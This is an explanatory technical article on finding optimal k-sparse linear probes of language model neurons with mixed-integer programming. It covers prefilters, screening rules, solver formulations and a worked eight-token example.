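# Exact k-sparse probes of language model activations by mixed-integer optimization

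## What a k-sparse probe is and why finding the best one is hard

A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that predicts a labelled property of text from the activations of at most k neurons in a language model. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, use these probes to find where a model represents a property, such as whether a passage is in French or a verb is in the past tense. A probe with access to a whole layer can often make the prediction, but it uses thousands of neurons. Limiting the probe to one, three or eight neurons leaves few enough for a person to inspect.

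Because a k-sparse probe can use only k neurons, someone has to choose which ones. Most studies rank the neurons by a simple score and keep the top k. An exact method instead writes the choice as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers (here a 0 or a 1 for each neuron). A solver then searches until it finds a set and proves that no other allowed set reaches a lower training objective. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) applied a version of this method to language models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* and called it optimal sparse probing (OSP).

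### Neurons, probes and the F1 score

Today's large language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Attention layers move information between tokens, while multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token separately. An MLP layer normalises the residual vector h, multiplies it by a matrix W, adds a bias d, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to each resulting number.

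a = σ(W · norm(h) + d)

Each entry of a is the activation of one neuron on that token. In the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, σ is GELU, a smooth function that leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and maps strongly negative ones to nearly zero. They use "neuron" only for these values after the nonlinearity, not for entries of the residual stream.

To build a probe, a researcher collects tokens labeled yes or no for some property, records a layer's activations on each token, and fits one weight per neuron plus an intercept. The probe predicts yes if the weighted sum of the activations plus the intercept is above zero. The neurons with nonzero weights are the probe's support, and a k-sparse probe is a linear probe whose support has at most k neurons. When the property belonged to a whole passage, such as its language, Gurnee and colleagues trained the probe on activations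 averaged over the passage.

Accuracy is a poor measure of such a probe when positives are rare. In the language data of the 2023 study about 11% of examples are positive, so a probe that always answers no is right 89% of the time. The usual measure is therefore the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the probe's yes answers that are correct) with recall (the share of true positives that the probe catches):

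F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The always-no probe has a recall of zero and earns nothing. Researchers compute F1 on held-out examples that played no part in the fitting.

### The objective

Fitting itself minimises a smoother quantity than F1. Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2017), in *Sparse Classification*, state the problem as follows, with xᵢ for the activations on token i and yᵢ for its label, coded +1 or −1:

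minimise Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, w·xᵢ + b) + (1/2γ)‖w‖², with at most k nonzero weights in w

The function ℓ is the training loss. Logistic regression uses log(1 + e^(−yt)), where t is the probe's total for the token. Support vector machines and OSP use the hinge loss max(0, 1 − yt), which is zero when t has the right sign and a magnitude of at least 1. The second part of the objective is the ridge term, which penalizes large weights. A small γ shrinks the weights strongly towards zero.

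Once the support is fixed, fitting the weights is an ordinary convex problem that standard software solves quickly. Choosing the support is the hard part. If c(S) denotes the lowest objective value that any weights on the support S can reach, best subset selection means finding the S with at most k members that minimizes c(S).

### Why look for small sets among neurons

A sparse probe can be fitted to the residual stream as well as to MLP neurons, but there is less reason to expect a good result. If one rotated the axes of the residual stream and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would compute the same function, apart from details of the normalisation. The architecture therefore gives no reason for a property to line up with any single axis. In an MLP layer, a rotation before GELU changes the result, because GELU acts on each neuron separately. MLP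 neurons are said to form a privileged basis for this reason, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that individual neurons mean something on their own. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that quirks of the training algorithm may also favour some residual axes.

They also tested this idea on compound words such as "social security" by comparing real neurons with random mixtures of neurons in early layers of a one-billion-parameter model. From each group, they took the 100 units with the largest gap between class averages and fitted a single-unit probe to each. The best 50 real neurons had higher F1 scores than the best 50 random mixtures, averaged over five random draws.

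Probes with k above 1 are useful because a model can represent more properties than it has neurons. This is called superposition, and it makes each neuron respond to several unrelated things. In the same model, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all respond to "social security" and to many other phrases. The sum of the three neurons separates "social security" almost perfectly from the other token combinations they observed, which a search limited to single neurons would miss.

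### How many sets there are

The largest model in the 2023 study has 524,288 neurons in 32 layers, or 16,384 a layer. The number of possible supports grows quickly with k, both for a full layer and for a short list of 50 candidates:

| Neurons in the probe | Sets among 50 candidates | Sets in a layer of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 16,384 |
| 2 | 1,225 | 134,209,536 |
| 3 | 19,600 | about 733 billion |
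| 8 | 536,878,650 | about 10²⁹ |

For k = 1, no solver is needed, because fitting a probe to every neuron and comparing the objective values finds the optimum. Exhaustive search is also practical for pairs from a short list of 50 neurons. At an assumed rate of 1,000 fits per second, the 1,225 pairs take little more than a second and the 19,600 triples take 20 seconds. But the seven models in the 2023 study have 146 layers in total, so testing 100 properties requires 14,600 searches, which would take more than three days for triples and about 39 days for sets of four. A single search over sets of eight would take six days. A solver therefore becomes worthwhile at about k = 3, and only after a faster score, called a prefilter, has cut the layer to a short list. For OSP, Gurnee and colleagues kept 50 neurons per layer, so a proof of optimality covers only those 50.

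### What NP-hardness means here

Best subset selection is NP-hard. If a method could solve every instance in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, it could also be used to solve a large family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve that quickly. Natarajan (1995), in *Sparse approximate solutions to linear systems*, studied the closely related problem of finding the fewest columns of a table whose weighted sum comes within a stated error of a target column. Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues, in *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems*, credit Davis, Mallat and Avellaneda (1997) with proving that the version with a fixed limit on the number of columns is NP-hard.

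Both proofs start from a covering puzzle. Given nine items and a list of triples of those items, the puzzle is to decide whether three of the triples cover every item exactly once. We can write this as a table with one row per item and one column per triple, with a 1 where the triple contains the item and a 0 elsewhere. The target is 1 in every row. Three columns contain only nine 1s, so they can match the target in all nine rows only if no two of them have a 1 in the same row, in which case their triples solve the puzzle. A method that always finds the best three columns would therefore solve the puzzle. The same translation works for any number of items, and the puzzle is a standard hard problem when that number is large.

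These proofs concern least-squares fitting, and Bertsimas and colleagues cite Natarajan for the classification problem as well. When k is small and fixed, trying every set of k neurons out of N takes roughly N^k steps, which is slow but not exponential in N. For the regression problem, Gupte and Vaikuntanathan (2021) show in *The Fine-Grained Hardness of Sparse Linear Regression* that no algorithm beats this brute-force search, provided that one of several popular conjectures in complexity theory holds.

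These hardness results describe the worst case. Language model activations are not constructed to encode a covering problem, so a solver may be able to rule out most candidate sets after evaluating a few. It may also fail to do so, and a researcher cannot tell in advance from hardness theory which will happen on a given layer.

### A poor ranking or a poor classifier

Ranking neurons takes a fraction of a second, but Gurnee and colleagues justify the slower exact search by a problem in earlier work on individual neurons. Researchers used to train a probe, rank the neurons with it, and then judge the ranking by how well the same probe did on the top k neurons. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, pointed out that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. A poor result may mean that the ranking chose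 poor neurons, or that the probe was poor even though its neurons were good.

To pull the two apart they crossed two classifiers with seven rankings: three ranking methods, the same three in reverse order, and a random order. They did this for 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in a multilingual version of the model BERT. In almost half of the combinations the results came out as one would hope, with every proper ranking above the random one and the random one above every reversed ranking. In the others the classifier could outweigh the ranking. In one group a classifier that assumes bell-shaped activations did better with random neurons, or even with a reversed ranking, than the linear classifier did with its own best neurons. In another group the advantage went the other way. For small sets the linear classifier even did better with its rival's ranking than with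 its own. (The "neurons" in this study are the 768 coordinates of BERT's word representations, not MLP activations, but the argument carries over.)

Antverg and Belinkov used approximate rankings because finding the optimal subset is NP-hard. They noted that one of these methods, a greedy search that adds one neuron at a time, checks every possibility only for sets of size one. An exact search rules out the ranking as the cause of a poor probe. When a set of three is proved best, no other three candidates would give the same kind of probe a lower training objective. If that probe is still poor, the cause must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the labels, the linear form, the amount of shrinkage, or a property that the model spreads over many neurons. The guarantee covers only the objective on the training data, so a different set can still have a higher F1 on held-out text.

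### From leaps and bounds to language models

Statisticians face the same selection problem when choosing variables for a linear regression. *Regressions by Leaps and Bounds* (Furnival and Wilson, 1974) showed how to find the best subsets of variables without examining all of them. Such shortcuts rely on the fact that removing variables from a regression can never improve its fit to the training data. If a regression on ten variables already fits worse than the best three-variable regression found so far, no three-variable regression within those ten can be the best, so all of them can be skipped. Furnival and Wilson put the saving at several orders of magnitude. Without such shortcuts, they estimated, a medium-sized computer of the day could compute every possible regression in five minutes for up to about 20 variables.

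Progress after that was slow. Forty years later, the standard R package built on their idea could still handle only about 30 variables. In *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens*, Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2015) argued that statisticians had dismissed the problem as intractable because of experience from the 1970s and 1980s. By their account, mixed-integer software became 580,000 times faster on equal hardware between 1991 and 2013, and hardware became about 320,000 times faster over nearly the same years. They wrote best subset selection as a mixed-integer program and solved problems with hundreds of variables and thousands of observations to proven optimality in minutes. With thousands of variables and only 50 or 100 observations, they found near-optimal sets in minutes but needed hours for the proof. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection,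 and the Lasso* (2017), which set out to replicate and extend their simulations, also treats problems of this size as tractable.

The proof depends on two numbers that the solver updates as it runs. The upper bound is the objective value of the best support found so far, and the lower bound is a value that no support can beat. The difference between them is the optimality gap. When the gap reaches zero, the best support found is optimal. If the user stops the solver early, the gap still limits how far that support's objective value can be from the optimum, a guarantee that a ranking does not provide.

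In *Sparse Classification*, Bertsimas and colleagues extended the exact approach from regression to classification, using the objective given above. They report optimal solutions within minutes for problems with tens of thousands of observations and variables. One test used gene expression in 1,145 lung cancer patients, with 14,858 genes to choose from, close to the number of neurons in a large MLP layer. Their sparse classifiers used 50 genes with logistic loss and 30 with hinge loss. The lasso, a common method that penalises the absolute size of the weights, used 171 for similar accuracy.

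Dimitris Bertsimas also co-authored the 2023 study that brought the method to language models. The study, by Gurnee and colleagues, covers seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and more than 100 properties in ten collections, including parts of speech, programming languages, compound words and the occupations of people named in the text. They ran OSP for k from 1 to 8 and compared its F1 scores with those of faster methods.

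### Eight tokens and seven neurons

A small artificial data set shows why exact search is useful. It has eight tokens, one for each combination of y, u and v, which are each +1 or −1. The label is y. The seven neurons are A = y + 2u, B = u, C = y + v, and four distractors equal to the products yu, yv, uv and yuv. Real GELU activations are almost never this negative, so these values are activations with each neuron's average subtracted. This subtraction changes only the probe's intercept.

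| Token | y | u | v | A | B | C | yu | yv | uv | yuv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 6 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
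| 7 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The best single neuron is C, whose squared correlation with y is 1/2, compared with 1/5 for A and 0 for B and each distractor. A contains the label plus a signal u that is twice as strong. B contains only u, so it can't predict y by itself. But A − 2B equals y on every token, and {A, B} is the only one of the 21 pairs that separates the labels without error. A method that scores neurons one at a time would score B no higher than the distractors.

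F1 is too coarse to rank even the single neurons in this example. A probe on C with a cut-off just below zero catches all four positives but wrongly flags tokens 5 and 7, so its precision is 2/3, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.8. A probe on A with a cut-off at −2 has the same F1. The hinge loss differs between the neurons. Without a ridge term, its lowest total is 4 for C, 16/3 for A and 8 for B.

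With k = 2 and again no ridge term, a solver that has tried only C has an upper bound of 4. The hinge loss is never negative, so 0 is a valid lower bound from the start. When the solver tries {A, B} with weights 1 and −2, the loss falls to 0 and the bounds meet, which proves the pair optimal without evaluating most of the others. The ridge term makes the proof harder. Those two weights now add 5/(2γ) to the objective and no support reaches zero, so the solver has to find a better lower bound before it can stop.

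## Cutting thousands of neurons down to a few dozen candidates

The exact solver searches only among the neurons that the prefilter keeps, so the final probe cannot include a discarded neuron, however useful it would have been.

### The mean difference

The researcher splits the labelled tokens into a training set and a held-out set, scores every neuron on the training tokens, and passes the m neurons with the highest scores to the solver. Gurnee and colleagues used the mean difference as the score:

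sⱼ = (average activation of neuron j on positive tokens) − (average activation of neuron j on negative tokens)

This takes one running sum per class for each neuron. A program can update the sums while the language model processes the text, without storing any activations.

The formula in the paper's appendix keeps the sign of the difference, while the main text describes the score as an absolute difference. A signed ranking puts neurons that are less active on positive tokens than on negative ones near the bottom, although a probe could use them just as well with a negative weight. The absolute value is therefore the better choice unless the researcher only wants neurons that are more active when the property is present.

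The filter must not use the held-out tokens to score neurons. If a layer had 16,384 independent neurons that carried no information about the label, the largest correlation between any of them and the label over 100 tokens would still be about 0.4 by chance. A filter that scored neurons on all 100 tokens, including the held-out ones, would pick neurons that happen to fit the held-out tokens too, and the held-out F1 would be too high.

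For every combination of model, layer and property, Gurnee and colleagues ran all their selection methods on only the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference, because the slower methods needed too much compute to run on full layers. They limited OSP further, to the top 50. Those 50 neurons are 2.4% of a layer in the smallest model, which has 2,048 neurons per layer, but 0.3% in the largest, so the cut-off is eight times as strict there.

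### Scaling the activations

Multiplying all of a neuron's activations by ten also multiplies its mean difference by ten, although the neuron separates the classes no better than before. A raw mean difference therefore favours neurons with large activations. In the eight-token example, A and C both score 2, but C is the better single neuron because A varies more within each class.

Dividing each score by the neuron's standard deviation removes this effect. A then scores 2/√5, or about 0.89, and C scores 2/√2, or about 1.41. For a given set of labels, this ranks neurons in the same order as their correlation with the label, and so does the F-statistic, which compares the variation between classes with the variation within them. Gurnee and colleagues compared the F-statistic with the raw mean difference, and the average F1 scores agreed to within 0.001 for every k from 1 to 8. However, both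 methods started from the 1,024 neurons with the largest raw mean difference. This weakens the evidence that the two scores work equally well, because a neuron with small but very consistent activations may already have been missing.

Scaling also changes the solver's objective, because a neuron with small activations needs a large weight, which raises the ridge term. It makes sense to use the same scaling for the filter and the probe, and in at least one case the mean difference is then exactly the right score.

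The hinge loss max(0, 1 − yt) is never smaller than 1 − yt. For n tokens, half of them positive, replacing the loss by this smaller quantity gives

objective ≥ n − Σⱼ (gⱼwⱼ − wⱼ²/2γ), where gⱼ = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢⱼ = (n/2)·sⱼ

The intercept drops out because the classes are the same size. Giving both classes the same total weight in the loss, as Gurnee and colleagues did, has the same effect. Each neuron lowers the right-hand side the most, by γgⱼ²/2, at the weight wⱼ = γgⱼ. If γ is small enough, every token's total stays between −1 and 1 at these weights. The hinge loss then equals 1 − yt on every token, so the bound is exact and the best k neurons are the k with the largest absolute mean difference. As γ grows, this argument no longer justifies the ranking.

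### A proof about the list, not the layer

A closed optimality gap proves only that the set is the best among the neurons on the list. The upper bound also holds for the whole layer, because the solver's set is in the layer too, but the lower bound may not, because a set that includes a neuron off the list may have a lower objective. For k = 3, a list of 50 neurons covers only about one in 37 million of the triples in a layer of 16,384. An accurate report would describe the result as "the best three of the 50 neurons with the largest mean difference" and state the scaling and the value of γ.

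Filtering partly brings back the problem that Antverg and Belinkov raised, because it uses a ranking to choose the 50 candidates. If the certified set classifies poorly, the filter may have removed neurons that would have improved it.

This happens in the example, where A and C have a mean difference of 2 and B and the four distractors have 0. A filter with m = 2 keeps A and C and drops B. With k = 2, {A, C} is the only pair left, so the solver certifies it. No probe on that pair can classify all eight tokens correctly. The values of (A, C) are (3, 0) on token 2, (−1, 0) on token 4 and (1, 0) on token 5, which is halfway between the other two. The probe's total for token 5 is therefore the average of its totals for tokens 2 and 4, whatever the weights. If the probe correctly classifies those two as yes, it also classifies token 5 as yes, but token 5's label is no.

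Whether the filter has done any harm by the solver's own standard depends on the ridge term:

| Pair | Objective at γ = 1/40 | Objective at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| {A, C} | 6.4 | 2.94 |
| {A, B} | 7.2 | 2.5 |

At γ = 1/40, shrinkage is strong enough to make {A, C} the best of the 21 pairs, and the filter keeps both neurons. At γ = 1, the best pair is {A, B}, which the solver cannot find because the filter has removed B.

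B carries no signal alone, but it cancels the interference in A. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. In a language model, suppose one neuron responds to French and to legal vocabulary, and another responds to legal vocabulary in any language. If legal passages are equally common among French and non-French passages, the second neuron has a mean difference of zero. Subtracting it from the first would still leave a much cleaner signal for French.

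A mean difference filter works well for neurons that share a signal, but it can fail when one neuron has to be subtracted from another. The three neurons whose sum isolates "social security" in the Pythia model all respond to the phrase, so each has a positive mean difference. Their other responses largely fall on different phrases, and the sum is highest where all three respond together.

### Other ways to build the list

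The simplest remedy is a longer list, but it extends further down the same ranking, and a neuron that scores zero is at the bottom. Going from 50 to 100 candidates also multiplies the number of possible sets of three neurons by 8 and sets of eight by almost 350, though a solver does not have to examine them all.

A researcher can instead fit one probe to all the neurons together, with a light penalty on the absolute size of the weights (an L1 penalty), and keep the neurons with the largest weights. A neuron can then get a nonzero weight because it corrects another. In the example, with the hinge loss and a light enough penalty, this probe gives A and B the weights 1 and −2 and every other neuron zero, because of all the weights that separate the labels with a margin of 1, these have the smallest total absolute size. Gurnee and colleagues report that, after the cut to 1,024 neurons, ranking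 them took an average of 7.8 seconds with the L1 probe and 0.3 seconds with the mean difference.

In their results, the L1 ranking had a slightly higher average F1 than OSP from k = 6 upwards (0.906 against 0.902 at k = 8). This may be because OSP chose from only 50 neurons, while the L1 ranking chose from 1,024, so OSP's list could have been missing useful candidates. The difference could also come from OSP's strong ridge term, or from OSP often running out of time at larger k.

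Another approach starts from the current best probe and looks for neurons that correlate with its errors. In the example, a least-squares fit of the label on A and C has weights 1/9 and 4/9, leaving an unexplained part, or residual, of (4y − 2u − 4v)/9. B correlates with this residual, but the four distractors do not. Adding the neuron with the strongest correlation to the list therefore adds B, which lets the solver find {A, B}. This only works once A is in the probe. The residual of a probe on C alone is (y − v)/2, which is uncorrelated with B, so the first round would add A and only the second would add B.

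Several fast heuristics already use a step of this kind to improve a set. The search in *Learning Sparse Classifiers* (Dedieu, Hazimeh and Mazumder, 2020) removes one variable from the set, computes how steeply the loss would fall for each variable outside it, and tries only the steepest ones as replacements. Trying about 5% of the variables often gave the same answer as trying all of them. For a layer of 16,384 neurons, 5% is about 820. The search in *Fast Sparse Classification for Generalized Linear and Additive Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) chooses replacements similarly and skips a candidate as soon as a lower bound on its loss exceeds the best loss found so far. That bound holds the other variables' weights fixed, so skipping a candidate does not prove that it is outside the best set. Both searches can put useful neurons on the list, but neither guarantees the best set for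 the layer.

Dedieu and colleagues also describe an exact algorithm, integrality generation, that does keep the guarantee for all variables. It starts with a short list of variables that must be either in or out. It keeps the other variables too, but allows them to be partly in, for example with a value of 0.3, which makes the problem much easier to solve. The relaxed problem allows every solution that the original allows, so its optimum is a lower bound for the original. If all the other variables come out as exactly 0 or 1, the solution is optimal for the full problem. If some come out as fractions, the algorithm adds the largest of them, up to ten, to the list and solves again.

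They report solving problems with about 50,000 variables and 1,000 samples to optimality, some of them in minutes. Their formulation penalizes each variable used instead of limiting the number of variables to k. The method works best when the penalty is high enough to keep the solution very sparse.

### Safe screening rules

A screening rule is called safe if it discards only variables proved to be absent from the optimal solution. Safe rules are well established for the lasso, and *Gap Safe screening rules for sparsity enforcing penalties* (2016) describes them for penalties of that type. A lasso rule guarantees only that a variable has zero weight in the lasso solution, which may use different variables from the best subset. A probe with at most k neurons therefore needs a rule derived for the best-subset problem.

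The objective value of any support with k neurons is an upper bound U on the optimal value. For a given neuron j, the researcher can compute a lower bound on the objective of every support that contains j. If this lower bound is higher than U, no optimal support contains j, so deleting j doesn't change the answer.

In the example with γ = 1/40 and k = 2, the pair {A, C} gives U = 6.4. By the inequality above, A and C can each lower the objective from 8 by at most 32γ = 0.8, and the other neurons cannot lower it at all. A pair that contains B can include at most one of A and C, so its objective is at least 8 − 0.8 = 7.2. This is more than 6.4, so the rule discards B, and it discards the four distractors for the same reason. Any pair missing A or C has the same lower bound, so the best pair must be {A, C}, and screening finds it without any search.

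At γ = 1 the same bound is 8 − 32 = −24, so it excludes no neurons. No valid rule could remove B at this γ, because B belongs to the best pair. The rule is safe only with respect to the stated objective, and at γ = 1/40 it correctly discards the neuron that an error-free pair would need.

Atamtürk and Gómez (2020), in *Safe Screening Rules for ℓ0-Regression*, derived rules of this kind for least-squares regression. They first solve a relaxed problem in which variables may be partly in, which gives a lower bound L. They then compute δⱼ for each variable, the square of the sum over all observations of the variable times the relaxed solution's residual. With δ₍ₖ₎ as the k-th largest of these values, they discard a variable outside the top k if

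L + γ(δ₍ₖ₎ − δⱼ) > U

The bound L is attained with the top k variables fully included. Forcing in a variable j from outside the top k replaces the k-th, which raises the bound by the difference between their contributions. The paper's ridge term is (1/γ)‖w‖², without the factor of one half. Once L and U are known, one pass through the variables is enough to screen them. Branch-and-bound solvers usually compute both at the start anyway.

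The rules work much better with a strong ridge term. In 540 synthetic problems with 1,000 variables and 500 observations, they determined whether to include or exclude 76% of the variables on average. They settled 93% and 97% in the two settings with the strongest ridge term, but only 28% in the weakest, and almost none there when the data were also very noisy. Correlation between the variables mattered relatively little, which is encouraging for neurons.

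The same approach works for classification. Deza and Atamtürk (2022), in *Safe Screening for Logistic Regression with ℓ0-ℓ2 Regularization*, derived rules for logistic loss with either a limit of k variables or a penalty per variable. They tested the penalty version on three real data sets with 10,000 to 28,467 variables, about as many as the neurons in a large MLP layer. The rules removed at least 92% of the variables in every run. Screening cut the number of runs that did not finish within 12 hours from 7 of 18 to 1.

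These results do not transfer directly to probes. Two of the three data sets had only about 100 observations, while a probing data set usually has thousands of tokens, and neither paper tests neuron activations. But Deza and Atamtürk found in synthetic tests that more observations led to more screening. The ridge term in OSP may also be strong enough for screening to work well, since Gurnee and colleagues note that it often has to be fairly strong for their solver to finish quickly. A reasonable procedure would be to run a safe rule on the whole layer first and use the mean difference only if too many neurons survive. If the safe rule alone leaves a short enough list, the solver's proof of optimality applies to the whole layer.

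### Doubling the list

When no safe rule is strong enough, a researcher can test the filter by rerunning the exact search with m doubled and everything else unchanged, including the training tokens, the scaling, γ and k. The longer list contains the shorter one, so the proved optimum can only fall or stay the same. If it rises, one of the searches did not finish or the code has a bug.

If doubling the candidate list leaves the support unchanged, the added neurons did not improve the solution. If the support changes and the objective falls, the first list was too short, and the researcher should double the list again. A tiny fall with a very different support suggests that many sets are almost equally good, in which case the individual neurons deserve little weight. If the second search does not finish, its lower bound still limits how much the shorter list can have raised the objective. For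 example, if the optimum with 50 neurons is 310 and the unfinished search with 100 neurons has a lower bound of 300, the cut from 100 to 50 raised the objective by at most 10.

The test can miss the neurons that the filter is most likely to lose. In the example at γ = 1, doubling m from 2 to 4 adds two of the five neurons that score zero. If ties are broken at random, B is one of the two in 4 of 10 cases. In the other 6, the solver certifies {A, C} again, and the list wrongly appears to have been long enough. The test is much stronger if half of the new places go to neurons that correlate with the residual of the first probe. One of the two new places would then go to B, and the solver would find {A, B}.

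## Writing the choice of neurons as a mixed-integer program

To choose among the m neurons on the list, a solver needs variables and constraints. Each neuron j gets a variable sⱼ, which is 1 if the probe may use the neuron and 0 if it may not. (The letter s stood for the mean difference above. From here on it stands for this variable, and Δⱼ stands for the mean difference.) The program minimises the same objective as before, the training loss plus the ridge term, subject to

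Σⱼ sⱼ ≤ k, every sⱼ equal to 0 or 1, and wⱼ = 0 whenever sⱼ = 0

The last condition is a logical rule, and there are several ways to put it in a form a solver can use. If set up correctly, they all allow the same probes, but they give different lower bounds when the solver relaxes the program by letting each sⱼ take fractional values. The lower this first bound is, the longer the solver has to search to prove that a probe is optimal.

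The figures below for the eight-token example use squared loss, ½(y − t)² for a token with total t, because the objective values then have simple formulas. With k = 2 and γ = 1, the best pair is {A, B}, with an objective of 1.45 and weights of 0.64 and −1.13. The pair {A, C} has an objective of 1.88.

### Three ways to switch a neuron off

The oldest method, called big-M, picks a constant M and adds the constraint

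−M·sⱼ ≤ wⱼ ≤ M·sⱼ

If sⱼ is 0, the weight must be 0. If sⱼ is 1, the weight can be anything between −M and M.

A large M gives a weak lower bound. In the relaxed program, sⱼ can be as small as |wⱼ|/M, so the limit on the number of neurons becomes Σⱼ|wⱼ| ≤ kM. If M is 100 and the weights are around 1, each sⱼ can be about 0.01, and all 50 candidates together use about 0.5 of the k = 3 allowed. The bound is then the objective of a probe on all the candidates. In the example, a probe on all seven neurons reaches 1.10. M must be at least 1.13 to allow the best weights for {A, B}. Any such M also allows the weights of the seven-neuron probe, since the largest is 0.86 and their absolute values add up to 1.58, so no valid M gives a first bound above 1.10.

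A small M can exclude the true optimum. With M = 0.5, the weight on B cannot go below −0.5, and the best objective for {A, B} rises to 2.00. The solver then returns {A, C} at 1.88 and reports a gap of zero. Users often check whether any weight in the answer has hit the limit, which would miss this error because the weights of {A, C} are only 0.11 and 0.42.

The ridge term gives a safe value for M. If some support reaches the objective value U, no weight in an optimal probe can have a ridge penalty above U, so |wⱼ| ≤ √(2γU). In the example, {A, C} gives U = 1.88 and a safe M of 1.94. Xie and Deng (2018), in *Scalable Algorithms for the Sparse Ridge Regression*, describe a tighter method that computes the largest value each weight can take while the objective stays below U. It requires solving two convex programs per variable, which they consider very time-consuming when there are many variables,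 but a list of 50 neurons requires only 100 small programs.

A very large M also causes numerical trouble, as Bertsimas, Cory-Wright and Pauphilet (2019) point out in *A unified approach to mixed-integer optimization problems with logical constraints*. Solvers usually treat a value within about 0.00001 of a whole number as whole. With M = 100,000, a neuron with sⱼ = 0.00001 counts as switched off but can still have a weight of 1.

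Commercial solvers such as Gurobi also accept the rule "if sⱼ = 0, then wⱼ = 0" directly, as an indicator constraint, so the user does not have to choose M. However, the rule only applies when sⱼ is exactly 0. At sⱼ = 0.01 it leaves the weight free, so the relaxed program is again a probe on the whole list unless the solver derives its own limits on the weights. According to *A new perspective on low-rank optimization* (2021), early exact methods for best subset selection scaled badly because they relied on big-M or on similarly weak implicit forms of the rule.

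The perspective formulation enforces the rule that wⱼ must be 0 when sⱼ is 0 by replacing wⱼ² in the ridge term with wⱼ²/sⱼ. When sⱼ is 1, this is the ordinary ridge term. When sⱼ is 0, the term is infinite for any nonzero weight and zero for a zero weight. When sⱼ is fractional, the penalty is larger than usual, for example ten times larger at sⱼ = 0.1, which discourages spreading the weights thinly over all the neurons. The name comes from a general construction that turns a convex function f(w) into s·f(w/s), which is convex in w and s together. For f(w) = w² it gives w²/s. To pass this to a solver, the user adds a variable rⱼ ≥ 0 for each neuron with the constraint wⱼ² ≤ rⱼsⱼ, and puts rⱼ in the objective in place of wⱼ². Solvers can handle this second-order cone constraint, and it needs no M.

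The perspective formulation needs a ridge term. Without one, it reduces to big-M, as *Grouped Variable Selection with Discrete Optimization* (2021) notes. When the ridge term is weak, big-M can give the better bound. *Sparse Regression at Scale* (Hazimeh, Mazumder and Saab, 2020) proves this for least-squares regression with a fixed penalty for each variable used. Let w be the weight at which the ridge cost equals that penalty. If M is at most w/2, the big-M bound is at least as high as the perspective bound. If M is larger than w and the relaxed weights stay within M, the perspective bound is at least as high as the big-M bound. Both constraints can also go into the same program. In that paper's tests, adding a tight but valid M to the perspective formulation made the same solver more than 90 times faster in some cases.

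### Hinge, logistic and squared loss

The loss and the formulation determine the type of program. Squared loss with big-M gives a mixed-integer quadratic program, which has a quadratic objective and linear constraints, while the perspective formulation gives a mixed-integer second-order cone program. Hinge loss gives the same two types if the user adds one variable ξᵢ per token, with ξᵢ ≥ 0 and ξᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b), and minimises the sum of the ξᵢ plus the ridge term. Logistic loss contains an exponential, which fits neither type, so it requires a more general kind of cone or an approximation by straight lines.

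Squared loss is the easiest to compute with, but it suits classification poorly because it penalises answers for being too clearly right. A positive token with a total of 3 has a loss of 2, the same as a positive token with a total of −1, which the probe gets wrong. Hinge loss is 0 for the first token and 2 for the second, and logistic loss is about 0.05 and 1.31.

Gurnee and colleagues probably chose hinge loss for OSP for its speed. In Bertsimas and colleagues' tests on synthetic data, their method needed about a third as many cuts with hinge loss as with logistic loss. Cuts are the linear inequalities from which the solver builds its lower bound. Hinge loss also keeps the calculation for each support simple, because that calculation is a quadratic program with a fixed range for each variable.

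After the search, Gurnee and colleagues fitted a new logistic probe on the chosen neurons and measured its F1 score. The proof of optimality applies only to the hinge objective, so another support could be better under logistic loss.

The reduction below needs a convex loss. Minimising the number of errors would be more direct, but an error count is not convex. For a nonconvex loss, the same steps give only a lower bound on the objective, as Bertsimas and colleagues note in the 2021 version of their paper. For an error count, that bound is no better than zero.

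### Class weights

When positives are rare, the unweighted loss favours a probe that classifies every token as negative. Suppose that 110 of 1,000 tokens are positive. A probe with all its weights at zero and an intercept of −1 has a hinge loss of 2 on each positive and 0 on each negative, a total of 220. With an intercept of 0, the total is 1,000.

The balanced class weights that Gurnee and colleagues used remove this advantage. The usual formula multiplies each positive token's loss by n/(2n₊) and each negative token's loss by n/(2n₋), where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative tokens. Here the factors are 4.55 and 0.56, which give each class a total weight of 500. The always-no probe then has a loss of 1,000, the same as with an intercept of 0. Multiplying each token's loss by a factor ρᵢ leaves the program otherwise unchanged, because the factors are constants computed beforehand.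 Raising the weight of the positives further makes the probe catch more of them but also produce more false alarms.

### Reducing the program to a function of s

The formulations above ask the solver to find the weights and the support at the same time. Bertsimas and colleagues removed the weights from the integer program, which leaves only the variables sⱼ. What remains is the function c from the first section, the lowest objective value that any weights on a given support can reach, now written in terms of s:

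c(s) = minimum over w and b of Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, w·xᵢ + b) + (1/2γ) Σⱼ wⱼ², using only neurons with sⱼ = 1

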